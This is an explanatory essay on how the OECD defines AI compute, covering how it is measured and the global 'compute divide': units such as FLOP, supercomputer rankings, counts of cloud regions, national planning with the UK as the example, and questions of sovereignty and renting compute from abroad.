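# AI compute as the OECD defines it, and the compute divide

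## What the OECD means by "AI compute"

AI compute is the chips, memory, storage and networks on which people build and run artificial intelligence, together with the software that makes them work as one machine. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly wealthy countries that develops common standards and statistics, proposed a definition of the term in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). Many governments had by then published AI strategies without checking whether their country had the computers to carry them out. They needed a shared definition before they could count AI compute or compare how much each country had. The OECD also feared "compute divides", in which some countries and institutions can develop advanced AI and others cannot.

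### Training, inference and accelerators

Most current AI systems use machine learning, and many of them use neural networks, which are models made up largely of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, changes the weights slightly, and repeats the cycle a vast number of times. After training, the weights stay fixed. During inference, the computer applies them to a new input, such as a question or a photograph, to produce an output.

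One training run takes far more compute than one inference and also needs memory for the training data, so developers usually train models in large central facilities. Inference can run on something as small as a phone. But the OECD points out that inference usually takes more compute in total over a system's lifetime, because developers train a model a few times and users run it constantly. A country that only uses models from abroad may therefore still need a good deal of AI compute.

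Both kinds of work consist mainly of simple arithmetic that a machine can do in parallel. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, is poorly suited to this. AI accelerators are chips that carry out many calculations at once. The OECD's 2025 paper *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* lists three types. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games, are by far the most common. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips that users can reconfigure for a particular task after manufacture. Application-specific integrated circuits, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), have a fixed design for one purpose.

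### Operations and operations per second

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) compares the number of operations to the length of a journey, which is fixed, while the time the journey takes depends on the vehicle. Multiplying speed by time gives the total number of operations. A machine that sustains one petaFLOP/s, a quadrillion operations per second, for the 86,400 seconds in a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives this conversion and treats the total as a stock and the speed as a flow.

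The abbreviations are easy to confuse, because "FLOPS" usually means the speed, "FLOPs" often means the total, and the two sound identical. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs", use "FLOP" or "FLOP/s" instead* quotes a chat message that confuses a speed with a total. Its writer compared the human brain's speed, about 10¹⁶ "flops", with the total for training the language model GPT-3, about 10²³, and concluded that GPT-3 had used ten million times more than the brain. Dividing the total by the speed gives ten million seconds, so on these figures GPT-3's training took as many operations as a brain performs in a little under four months.

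The OECD makes a similar mistake. In its summary and its chapter on trends, it reports that the compute needed to train modern systems had grown by hundreds of thousands of times since 2012, and it gives the unit as operations per second. The growth factor is right, but the unit should be total operations. One of the OECD's sources, a 2018 analysis by the AI company OpenAI, estimated the total operations in the largest training runs and found growth of more than 300,000 times. The difference matters for a reader in a ministry because speed grew far less. By the OECD's own comparison, the fastest supercomputer of November 2022 was about 630 times as fast as that of November 2009. Heim reports that commentators at the time attributed the extra growth in training compute to higher spending.

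### How the definition arose

The OECD first planned to survey computing capacity in its member countries, 37 at the time. *Computation as a National Resource*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the launch of a task force to do this under Keith Strier, a vice president of the chip designer NVIDIA. The survey was to exclude military systems, commercial services and "edge" devices, meaning phones, sensors and other equipment at the user's end of a network.

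When the OECD published the blueprint on 28 February 2023, Strier co-chaired the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and Tamsin Heath of the UK government's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Between April 2021 and April 2022, the group held eight meetings, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey that drew 118 complete responses. The group found that specialists broadly agreed on the core elements of AI compute but that no standard definition existed. The blueprint, which the OECD reissued in June 2023, presents its definition as a working one, open to refinement.

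The DeepLearning.AI item also says that companies selling processing power have an incentive to encourage governments to invest in it. This is worth keeping in mind because NVIDIA is a co-chair. A definition built around specialised equipment draws attention to what such companies sell, although the same blueprint also says to policy makers that a data-science laptop can be a powerful tool for innovation.

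### The definition and its four properties

The expert group says AI computing resources "include" one or more stacks of hardware and software, which people use to run "specialised AI workloads" in an "efficient" way. The group draws four properties from this definition.

AI compute comes in stacks, which are layers of components that work together. Heim describes a computer as logic, memory and the interconnect between them, and observes that in modern machines the logic often sits idle because the interconnect cannot supply data fast enough. The OECD warns in its competition paper that even the most advanced GPUs would also stand partly idle without good software. NVIDIA's CUDA, the software environment through which AI programs use its GPUs, has become close to an industry standard. Counting chips alone can therefore overstate a country's computing capacity.

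The stacks are also specialised for AI, though the wording on this is slightly inconsistent. In the definition, "specialised" describes the workloads, but in the group's explanation it describes the equipment. An ordinary server that runs an AI model meets only the first reading.

AI compute requirements range from laptops and workstations to the data centres of the largest cloud companies, depending on the application, the size of the system and the stage of its life. AI compute therefore has no minimum size. This range describes demand and doesn't distinguish AI compute from other computing.

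According to the OECD's expert group, AI compute differs from general-purpose compute in that it can handle AI workloads efficiently, for example in running time and energy use.

The OECD distinguishes AI compute from two related terms. "Compute" means general-purpose computing resources, which need not be designed for AI. "National AI compute capacity" means all the resources that a country can use to develop and use AI towards its policy goals. The blueprint's planning questions concern this capacity, which may be wider than the country's AI compute because it includes general-purpose machines that could be used for AI.

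### Hard cases

A student's workstation with a GPU is the easiest case to classify as AI compute, because the OECD expert group names workstations in its explanation and a GPU is the kind of parallel hardware the group has in mind. The case for including a workstation without a GPU is weaker.

A phone that runs a model is harder to classify as AI compute. It seems to qualify, because the blueprint lists edge devices among the places where AI compute can be located, although an early plan left them out. But in a later chapter the OECD says that edge devices may be less efficient and are often not specialised for AI, and efficiency and specialisation are the properties that should decide whether a device counts. A phone with a neural processing unit, a type of chip that the OECD counts as specialised, fits the definition better than one without.

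General-purpose servers also commonly do AI work. A large cloud provider, which asked the OECD not to name it, estimated that its business customers spent 7 to 10% of their computing budgets on AI. About 60% of that AI spending went on platforms with accelerators and about 40% on platforms based on CPUs. Out of every 100 dollars these customers spent on computing, roughly 3 or 4 paid for AI on CPU-based machines. Excluding such machines from AI compute would miss a large part of what these customers spent on AI, but including them would count almost any server. The estimate comes from one firm, dates from before 2023, and measures spending, not computation. CPUs are less efficient at AI work, so the 40% probably bought a smaller share of the operations. By 2025 the OECD was describing general-purpose chips as impractical for AI at its current stage, and the estimate is no guide to spending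 today.

The OECD's definition of AI compute refers to stacks "used" for AI, but the explanation refers to what they "can" support. A scientific supercomputer might train AI models for a few weeks a year and simulate the climate at other times. It would count as AI compute only during those weeks if the test is use, but all year if the test is capability. A national count could therefore differ greatly between the two tests.

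Behind most of these cases lies the same gap. The expert group sets no threshold for "efficient", in time or in energy, and names no machine to compare against. The verb "include" adds to the looseness, since a list of what AI compute includes does not say what falls outside it. (In the main text the OECD also gives a version without that verb, which reads like a closed definition.)

In a newer dataset, *AI compute*, the OECD sorts the chips that cloud companies offer into four tiers by the AI work they can handle. Top-tier chips can handle training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a narrower task) and inference. Second-tier chips can handle fine-tuning and inference, third-tier chips only inference, and fourth-tier chips no AI work. The OECD assigns the tiers using documented capabilities and expert judgement, without a published efficiency figure. Judgements differ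 within the OECD. The dataset puts unspecified FPGAs in the bottom tier, while the competition paper describes FPGAs as well suited to AI.

### Other definitions

Heim, who contributed to the drafting of the blueprint, had earlier defined compute as the manipulation of information, or any type of calculation. This definition, which the OECD reprints in an annex, is broad enough to cover mechanical computers, quantum computers and the human brain. The more important difference is that Heim treats compute as an activity, while the OECD treats it as equipment. A hall of accelerators with the power off is AI compute in the OECD's sense, even though no compute takes place there in Heim's sense.

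The Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a policy institute founded by the former British prime minister, defines compute in *State of Compute Access* (2023) as the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale. It counts CPUs, quantum machines and even cooling equipment. TBI calls this broader than the OECD's definition. It does cover more kinds of equipment, and it clearly includes general-purpose servers. But "at scale" fits poorly with the student's workstation and the phone, which the OECD's definition includes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, offers a similarly broad definition and adds that, in discussions of AI, people typically use the word for the processing power needed to train and run models.

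The OECD later shortened its definition. *The geography of AI compute*, an article on a 2025 working paper that sets out a method for counting cloud facilities, defines AI compute as "the specialised hardware and software stacks required to train and run AI models". This version drops "include" and "efficient", and "specialised" now clearly describes the equipment. It is tidier and comes closer to excluding CPU servers, but "required" is a problem because few models strictly require one kind of chip. The OECD still mentions efficiency in the abstract of the working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, which describes hardware "designed to efficiently run AI workloads". A chip's design is easier to check than its performance, at least when its specification is published.

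### Why there is no single unit

The expert group looked for a unit of AI compute comparable to the kilowatt-hour, which measures electricity the same way whatever its source. It reported that an all-encompassing unit had not been possible because the stacks are too complex. Chips, memory and networks are measured in different units, and the slowest part can limit the others, so adding them up means little.

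A chip's speed depends on the number format and the type of calculation. The engineering notes *peak FLOPS* use NVIDIA's H100, a leading accelerator of 2023, as an example. The chip is rated at about 67 trillion operations per second when its ordinary arithmetic units work on 32-bit numbers. With a less precise 16-bit format, it can use 528 special units, each of which performs 1,024 operations per tick of a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, for a total of about 989 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA doubles this figure for calculations in which half the values are zero and the chip can skip them.

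The choice matters at the scale of current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science on AI risks, describes FLOP as a common measure of training compute. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, the largest training runs of 2025 likely used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at its 16-bit rating, and about 47,000 years at its 32-bit rating. Both ratings are peak speeds, which real workloads seldom reach.

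Heim is more hopeful and considers compute easier to measure than data quality or progress in algorithms. The two positions are compatible because they concern different quantities. Heim mainly wants to know how many operations went into one training run, which someone with the records can estimate. The expert group wanted to add up a whole country's equipment, which varies in type and age, and much of which is privately owned.

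### The compute divide

A compute divide is unequal access to AI compute. The OECD distinguishes a divide between countries, chiefly between advanced and emerging economies, from a divide within a country, chiefly between companies and universities. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed had already used the phrase in 2020 for the gap between companies and universities. Access depends on more than ownership, since researchers can rent accelerators from a cloud company abroad, and a university can own a cluster that it lacks the staff to run. Some later writers use the term more narrowly. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it to mean the concentration of capacity for the largest training runs in a few organisations, which also gives them control over what gets built and evaluated. The OECD's wider usage also covers an engineering school without a working GPU, even if nobody there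 wants to train a model that large.

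## How much AI compute a country has, and how much it needs

The OECD wants every government to be able to answer three questions about its national AI compute capacity: how much the country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries. *Computing to win*, an article that the US think tank the Atlantic Council published soon after the OECD set up its task force, raised these questions before the blueprint did and asserted that no government leader could answer them.

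Need is the hardest of the three to determine, because it depends on what a government wants. The OECD considers a country to have enough compute if its capacity can support the objectives of its national AI strategy. A country that plans to train its own large language model therefore needs far more than a neighbour of the same size that only wants its hospitals to use existing models. Current use can understate need, because researchers and firms make do with less when compute is expensive.

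### The parts of a national plan

The OECD divides planning for AI compute into three components (capacity, effectiveness and resilience) and lists questions for policy makers on each. The table paraphrases one question per component.

| Part | Component | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Availability | Does the amount of AI compute that exists differ from the amount people can get? |
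| Capacity | Use | Which companies, researchers and public bodies need AI compute? |
| Effectiveness | People | Does the country have enough workers with the skills to use it well? |
| Effectiveness | Policy | Do laws or regulations put undue burdens on users and providers? |
| Effectiveness | Innovation | Who pays for and carries out research on new compute technology? |
| Effectiveness | Access | Do usage rights keep out some groups, such as universities? |
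| Resilience | Security | Could the country still obtain hardware after a global supply shock? |
| Resilience | Sovereignty | How much capacity sits within the borders and under national law? |
| Resilience | Sustainability | Can the electricity grid support future needs in a sustainable way? |

To plan capacity, the OECD asks governments to assess the current supply of and demand for AI compute, forecast both, and then keep monitoring them. The forecasts matter because hardware ages quickly. One of the monitoring questions is what share of current equipment could become obsolete.

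The plan includes effectiveness because a compute divide can come from using machines badly as well as from lacking them. Suppose two countries own identical clusters, but one keeps its chips busy 60% of the time and the other 15%. A count of chips would show no divide, yet the first country gets four times as much work out of its equipment. The OECD lists a shortage of skilled workers, weak research systems, unsuitable laws and high costs as reasons even excellent machines may do little good. Buying more chips would not solve these problems.

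### Scaling up and scaling out

Two countries with the same total compute can also differ in what they can do with it. Ten thousand GPUs in one data centre can train a large model. If the same GPUs are spread over a hundred universities, they can give many students and researchers their first access to a GPU, but no single site could train that model in a reasonable time.

A country can invest in a few large systems for the biggest and most complex models, in fields such as precision medicine or autonomous vehicles, which the OECD calls scaling up. It can also invest in many small systems for education, training and wider adoption of AI, which the OECD calls scaling out. The OECD's examples of scaling out are Thailand and Indonesia, where universities have installed small AI clusters with government support. A country can do both, and Thailand also set up a national supercomputer centre in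 2019.

The OECD assumes that a workload cannot run across several supercomputers, but this may become less true. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, expect that companies without enough electricity at one site may increasingly split a training run between sites. That would help a company with several huge data centres much more than a hundred universities with one rack each.

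The best approach for a country depends on its starting point, and the OECD sketches two profiles. One is an emerging economy with a mature telecommunications network, few data centres and a low level of education in science and engineering. Its policy makers might look for ways to use the global supply of AI compute, form partnerships to build infrastructure and train workers, and aim for a baseline of capacity. The other is an advanced economy that also has a mature network, along with many data centres and a well-educated workforce. Its policy makers might study how easily local businesses can access existing compute, and invest further to stay competitive.

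The OECD offers these profiles only as illustrations, and many countries would fit neither. For example, a country with many engineers and few data centres has the skills of the second profile and the infrastructure of the first. Hardware is more likely than skills to hold such a country back, so advice to begin with basic training would miss the problem.

### What counts as domestic

A government has to decide which machines are its own before it can count its AI compute. Machines are often located in one country but owned or legally controlled from another. The OECD leaves much of the decision to each country. It suggests that "domestic" could mean inside the country and subject to its laws, and that capacity could count as "sovereign" if domestic laws apply to it.

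When a US company owns and runs a data centre in Poland, legal control is divided between the two countries, as *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory, which gives Poland a claim, and over its nationals abroad, including companies, which gives the United States another. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to answer government requests for data wherever it is stored. If "sovereign" only requires that a country's laws apply, both Poland and the United States could count the same data centre as sovereign compute.

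Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, US companies operated 27%, accounting for 56% of the investment. These figures are a rough guide to computing capacity, because most projects do not publish their capacity and the researchers used investment instead. They also could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, so the true US share may well be higher. The researchers warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control. A government's ability to obtain data or cut off a user depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

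Rented capacity abroad raises the opposite problem. If a Kenyan laboratory rents GPUs in Ireland, the machines are foreign by location, ownership and law, but they belong in Kenya's national AI compute capacity because Kenya can use them. A count by location would credit all of them to Ireland. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about their own country totals, since people can use many of the machines remotely. Counting by use also has a drawback, because access that depends on a foreign supplier can end when the contract does or when the supplier's government decides to end it.

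Joint supercomputers are a third case. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) pools European countries' money and machines. Its fastest system, JUPITER, is in Jülich, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a summary of a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, places it in Germany. A count by country based on such entries credits the whole machine to Germany and none of it to the other members. A government could instead claim a share in proportion to its funding or to the computing hours its researchers receive. The OECD acknowledges that joint projects complicate the count, but proposes no rule for dividing them.

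Even undisputed ownership may not give a country control of its AI compute. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to monitor, control and reliably run the computers, networks and energy supply. A ministry that owns a cluster outright but needs a foreign contractor to restart it has only legal sovereignty.

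### Counting supercomputers

The third question is how a country compares with others. The OECD had little data on this in 2023, so it used the TOP500 list. Since 1993 the list's compilers have ranked the world's fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations, a test called Linpack. In November 2022, China had 32% of the 500 machines and 11% of their combined measured speed. The United States had 25% of the machines and 44% of the speed.

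Dividing a country's share of the list's total speed by its share of the machines shows how its average machine compares with the average for the whole list. This ratio is 44/25, or about 1.76, for the United States and 11/32, or about 0.34, for China, so the average US machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one. China had the most machines but ranked third in total speed, behind the United States and Japan. Japan had 6% of the machines and 13% of the speed. A few very fast machines, such as Frontier in the United States and Fugaku in Japan, raise their countries' averages considerably.

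The total speed is more informative than the count, but neither measures AI compute. Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI work mostly uses less precise numbers. In June 2026, China's new LineShine came first on Linpack at 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is a quintillion operations per second). The Japanese company SoftBank's CHIE-4, which is full of NVIDIA accelerators, came 21st at 0.135. On a test that allows mixed precision, TOP500 put LineShine fourth at 7.92 exaflop/s and CHIE-4 seventh at 3.3. LineShine was about sixteen times as fast as CHIE-4 on Linpack, but less than two and a half times as fast on the mixed-precision test. According to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), LineShine contains no advanced AI chips.

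The list also leaves out machines whose operators do not enter them. In November 2022, HPCwire reported that China had at least two exascale systems (those that reach an exaflop/s) and had kept them off the list. Frontier, then in first place, had measured 1.1 exaflop/s, so two more machines of that class would have raised China's 11% considerably. China stopped submitting systems in 2023, and its count on the list fell from 162 to 30 by June 2026, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). That fall does not show that China lost four fifths of its supercomputers. China returned to the list with LineShine, but in November 2026 TOP500 (2026) noted that the country had reported no other big system.

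The absence of the large cloud companies is probably the more serious gap for AI. Most of them do not take part, although Microsoft has a machine in the top ten. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if these companies took part. Pilz and colleagues built a dataset of AI supercomputers from company announcements and other public sources, and rated each by the advertised speed of its AI chips. They put the United States at about 75% of total performance and China at 15% as of March 2025. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but consider the overall distribution broadly representative. The OECD itself presents its supercomputer totals as a preliminary proxy, and they are not reliable enough to be used as more than that.

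### Asking the users

The OECD also tried to learn about need by surveying people who use AI compute, in March and April 2022. Of the respondents, 27% said their organisation measured how much AI compute it had, 22% said it used some measures irregularly, 31% said it had no measures and 20% did not know. Some 52% had trouble getting enough AI compute. The top barrier was cost for 44%, expertise for 20% and availability for 13%.

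These percentages come from fewer people than the survey's 118 responses suggest. The main text of the blueprint calls all 118 complete, but its annex says that respondents "partially or fully completed" the survey. Only 78 people answered the question about measurement and 77 the one about access, so the 27% is about 21 people and the 52% about 40. The OECD gives 108 respondents for the question about barriers, so roughly 48 people named cost. That is more than the number who reported any trouble, so the 44% includes some people who had not reported a shortage of compute.

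The sample is also skewed, because the OECD aimed the survey at people who knew about AI compute and did not draw them at random. About 24% were in the United States and 14% in Canada, compared with 5% in Asia and 2% (two or three people) in Africa. Nearly two thirds worked in organisations with more than 250 staff. People who know the subject are probably more likely to measure their compute, so the 27% may be too high for organisations in general. The share reporting trouble could be too high or too low, because a survey on compute may attract people who lack it, while large employers can usually afford more. The survey is decent evidence that many specialists found compute hard to get and expensive in early 2022, but it cannot be used to measure any country's shortfall or to compare countries.

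### A recent plan: the United Kingdom

The OECD stated in the abstract of its paper's first version that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. By June 2023, it had softened "data" to "sufficient data". Readers can use the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) to check how much has changed since then.

The UK government gives one precise figure for the country's compute. The AI Research Resource, its public computing service for AI, had 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025, and the plan was to reach 420 by 2030 at a cost of more than £1 billion. The government does not state which number format the unit assumes, which matters as much here as it does for the H100's ratings. A larger problem is that public machines will make up only a small share of the UK's compute, and the government gives no figure in operations per second for the private remainder.

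The UK government forecasts that the country will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, three times the data centre capacity available in 2025. That implies about 2 gigawatts in 2025, but most of it was in buildings designed for ordinary business computing, so the figure does not measure AI compute. The forecast does not break down the need by sector or between training and inference.

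Power is also an awkward unit for forecasting compute over several years. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. If that continued for five years, a gigawatt of new machines in 2030 would be more than four times as fast as a gigawatt in 2025. Tripling the power could therefore increase compute far more than threefold.

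The UK government's comparison with other countries is mostly qualitative. It mentions multibillion-dollar public investments by the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and AI campuses of more than a gigawatt under construction elsewhere, but does not rank the UK's AI compute against theirs. It does say that a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh would be among the top five of 2025, but this compares single machines, not countries' total compute.

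The roadmap is more thorough on effectiveness and resilience. The UK government acknowledges that most public research systems would reach the end of their life within 18 months, which answers the blueprint's question about obsolescence. It plans national centres that provide training and support as well as machines. It also criticises earlier rules for allocating public compute because they put keeping the machines busy ahead of research results, so a high rate of use doesn't prove that compute is used effectively. On sovereignty, the government wants capacity that is physically in the UK and serves national goals, but it does not require British ownership and expects private partners to build and perhaps operate some of the systems.

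By 2025 the UK had a targeted plan that set out sums and dates and left sites to be chosen. It still lacked a figure for its total AI compute, which is the first item in the blueprint. The OECD has since developed a method for counting public cloud facilities by country, but that covers only part of the total. The UK government now labels this roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, and its targets may not bind the present government.

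## The compute divide between countries

Supercomputer rankings leave out most of the machines that do AI work, so researchers have turned to cloud companies' catalogues. A customer who rents an accelerator must choose a cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres that the provider names after a nearby city. Some regions offer the newest chips, some offer old ones and some offer none. Anyone can collect this information without a company's permission, which is unusual for data on AI compute.

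### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first such count in October 2023 for *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They listed every region of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and recorded which of five NVIDIA GPUs each region offered. They treated the A100 (2020) and H100 (2023) as chips for training, and the V100 (2017) as more useful for deployment, or inference. No provider offered the other two, the A800 and H800, which NVIDIA had made to get around US export restrictions on China.

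The OECD published the method in its 2025 working paper, which the same three researchers helped write. The paper extends the method to nine providers that receive more than 70% of world spending on public cloud services, and presents the 2023 count as a pilot. The six providers in that count had 187 regions in 39 economies. OECD member countries had 101 of those regions, and coincidentally 101 regions worldwide offered any of the GPUs. Thirteen members hosted public cloud compute suitable for training. Four more (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey, on the researchers' figures) hosted it for deployment only, and the other 21 hosted none.

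The table gives Lehdonvirta and colleagues' counts. A region that offers several chips appears in several columns.

| | All regions | Regions with GPUs | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| Other 37 economies | 124 | 52 | 45 | 21 | 1 |

China and the United States together had almost as many GPU regions as all other countries combined. China had more than the United States, but its regions mostly offered older chips. Outside the United States, only one region, in the Netherlands, offered the H100.

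Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the economies with training chips the "Compute North". This group included the United States, China and 15 other economies, nearly all of them rich. Another 13 economies had only V100 chips and form the "Compute South". The rest of the world had no public cloud AI compute and is called the "Compute Desert".

These labels cover only the public cloud, so they can be badly wrong about a country as a whole. Finland falls in the desert because its one cloud region offered none of the GPUs, but it hosts LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs, which the researchers consider a possible alternative to the commercial cloud. The researchers also left out Google's TPUs and the clusters that companies such as Meta build for their own use.

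The count also doesn't show how many GPUs each region has. The researchers interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers, and none could or would give those figures. The experts generally agreed that a US region probably had more of a given chip than a region elsewhere, so the true gap is likely wider than the table suggests.

### Grading availability zones

For its newer dataset, the OECD collects data automatically by querying the software interfaces of seven providers. It classifies availability zones, which are subdivisions of regions, instead of whole regions. It assigns each zone to one of the four tiers, from training down to no AI use, based on the best chip offered there. It then calculates the share of a country's zones in each tier.

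In a hypothetical case, one country has a single zone, which offers a top-tier chip, and another has 100 zones, 60 of which offer one. Their shares of top-tier zones are 100% and 60%, so the first country looks better equipped, even though it might have 200 top-tier chips and the second 300,000. If the first country then opened a second zone with no accelerators, its share would fall to 50%, although it would have lost no chips. The OECD also reports the number of zones, which partly corrects this distortion, but it acknowledges that the dataset doesn't include the number of chips.

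The best-chip rule hides differences in quality too. An A100 from 2020 and NVIDIA's much newer B300 both put a zone in the top tier, so a zone with a few A100s among thousands of older GPUs ranks the same as one full of B300s. The tiers also overlap, with Google's TPU v3 appearing in both the first and the second. The dataset does not yet cover Huawei, Oracle or the GPU rental company CoreWeave, so it undercounts China and the United States in particular.

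The OECD intended its cloud-region data to feed into the broader OECD.AI Index, which it published in February 2026. The index combines 28 indicators across five policy areas to compare how far countries have carried out the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles and policies that its members have adopted. Compute is one part of the index, and in composites of this kind a good score on one indicator can often offset a poor one on another, so a country's overall result does not show how many chips it has.

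### Estimates of actual capacity

To estimate how much AI compute goes to each country, the research group Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production data to track where accelerators end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States by October 2026 and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

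The US share is close to the 75% that Pilz and colleagues estimated, though their figure for China was higher, at 15%. Both estimates put the United States far ahead of China, even though China had more GPU cloud regions, 27 to 22. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute HAI, puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. This unit expresses the performance of all chips as the number of H100s that would match it. The total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The report also counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That count is a weaker measure of AI compute because it includes buildings of very different sizes and uses.

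China's share is the least certain of these figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. That implies a total of roughly 2 million, including 1.3 million that arrived legally or came from Chinese factories. Adding the low and high smuggling estimates to that 1.3 million gives between 1.6 and 2.9 million, or 9 to 17% of Stanford HAI's world total. Trade records show why the range is so wide. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) also treat public data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

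Even an accurate total of a country's compute would not show how much useful work the country can do. The total includes older accelerators that sit idle in one province and are no help to a firm in another that needs the newest ones. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that growing use of language models and AI agents has left China short of advanced capacity, while some of its lower- and mid-tier capacity is underused. She attributes the underuse to incompatible software, poor matching of supply with demand and weak scheduling.

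Totals also show a gap among rich countries that the cloud count missed. Australia, Italy and South Korea each had a region with A100s in 2023 and so belonged to the Compute North. But *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment, found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in any of the three. It also estimates that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

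According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity of colocation data centres, which rent out space to many customers, in June 2025. Low-income countries had less than 0.1%. These figures measure capacity in megawatts of electrical power for all kinds of computing, so they only roughly indicate where the AI chips are.

### The argument for compute at home

The distribution is very unequal, then, on every measure. Whether that harms the countries with little compute is a separate matter, and the argument that it does has four steps:

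1. AI makes economies more productive and gives an advantage to the countries that have it.
2. AI needs compute.
3. Countries without compute at home cannot get enough of it on acceptable terms.
4. Those countries will therefore fall behind.

The OECD starts its blueprint from something close to the first two claims. It describes AI as an opportunity for productivity and growth. Few people dispute that AI needs compute, and the OECD warns that governments without a plan for compute may put their economic goals at risk.

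The claim about terms of access is much less certain. A country without car factories can still have plenty of cars. If compute is like cars, maps of cloud regions show where the industry is located, and a country without any of that industry can still buy the compute it needs.

### Renting from abroad

The technical case for renting is strong, at least for training, because a developer can send data to a distant data centre, wait for the run to finish and download the model. Interviewees told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers around the world could usually train in US cloud regions without a significant loss of performance, and that this was one reason the chips had stayed there. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

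Distance matters more for some kinds of inference. A voice assistant becomes annoyingly slow if each reply has to cross an ocean. Some organisations also hold data that they may not send abroad. Neither problem necessarily requires compute in every country. A data centre in a neighbouring state may be close enough for a voice assistant. One of Lehdonvirta and colleagues' interviewees spoke of data that could not leave Europe, but a Portuguese firm could process such data in Spain.

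In the OECD's 2022 survey, users named cost as their main barrier far more often than availability. A national data centre may not lower that cost for local users unless the government subsidises it, because it has to buy its accelerators at world prices from the same few suppliers as data centres elsewhere.

*Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026), an article for the Center for Global Development, a think tank on global poverty, argues that many developing countries already have high public debt and little room for expensive AI industrial policy, and that governments often measure its full cost poorly. Grigorian considers it more realistic for governments to promote adoption by improving the conditions in which businesses put AI to productive use. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index of national AI projects by CNAS, a US security think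 tank, supports the point about budgets. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and few other countries have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars.

This objection is a good reason not to build large national clusters, but it does less to show that relying on compute abroad is safe, because firms that adopt AI need inference every day. A hospital that has reorganised its work around a rented model would suffer more from an interruption than one that never adopted AI.

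### When access can end

Some governments have restricted other countries' access to AI compute. The United States bans exports of A100s and H100s to China, and in the 2023 count no provider offered an H100 there. None of the six providers had AI compute in Russia or Iran, which are both under Western sanctions. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite 2023 reports that the US government was considering limits on renting cloud computing to Chinese AI developers, which would extend the restrictions from chips to remote access.

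These cases also show that compute inside a country can remain available after foreign sales stop. Chinese cloud companies bought some A100s before the export controls took effect, and in October 2023 they still offered them in nine regions. A customer who rents compute abroad lacks this protection, because the provider can close the account the same day.

Concentrated ownership adds to the risk. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so a country that rents from any of them depends on US policy as well as on the company.

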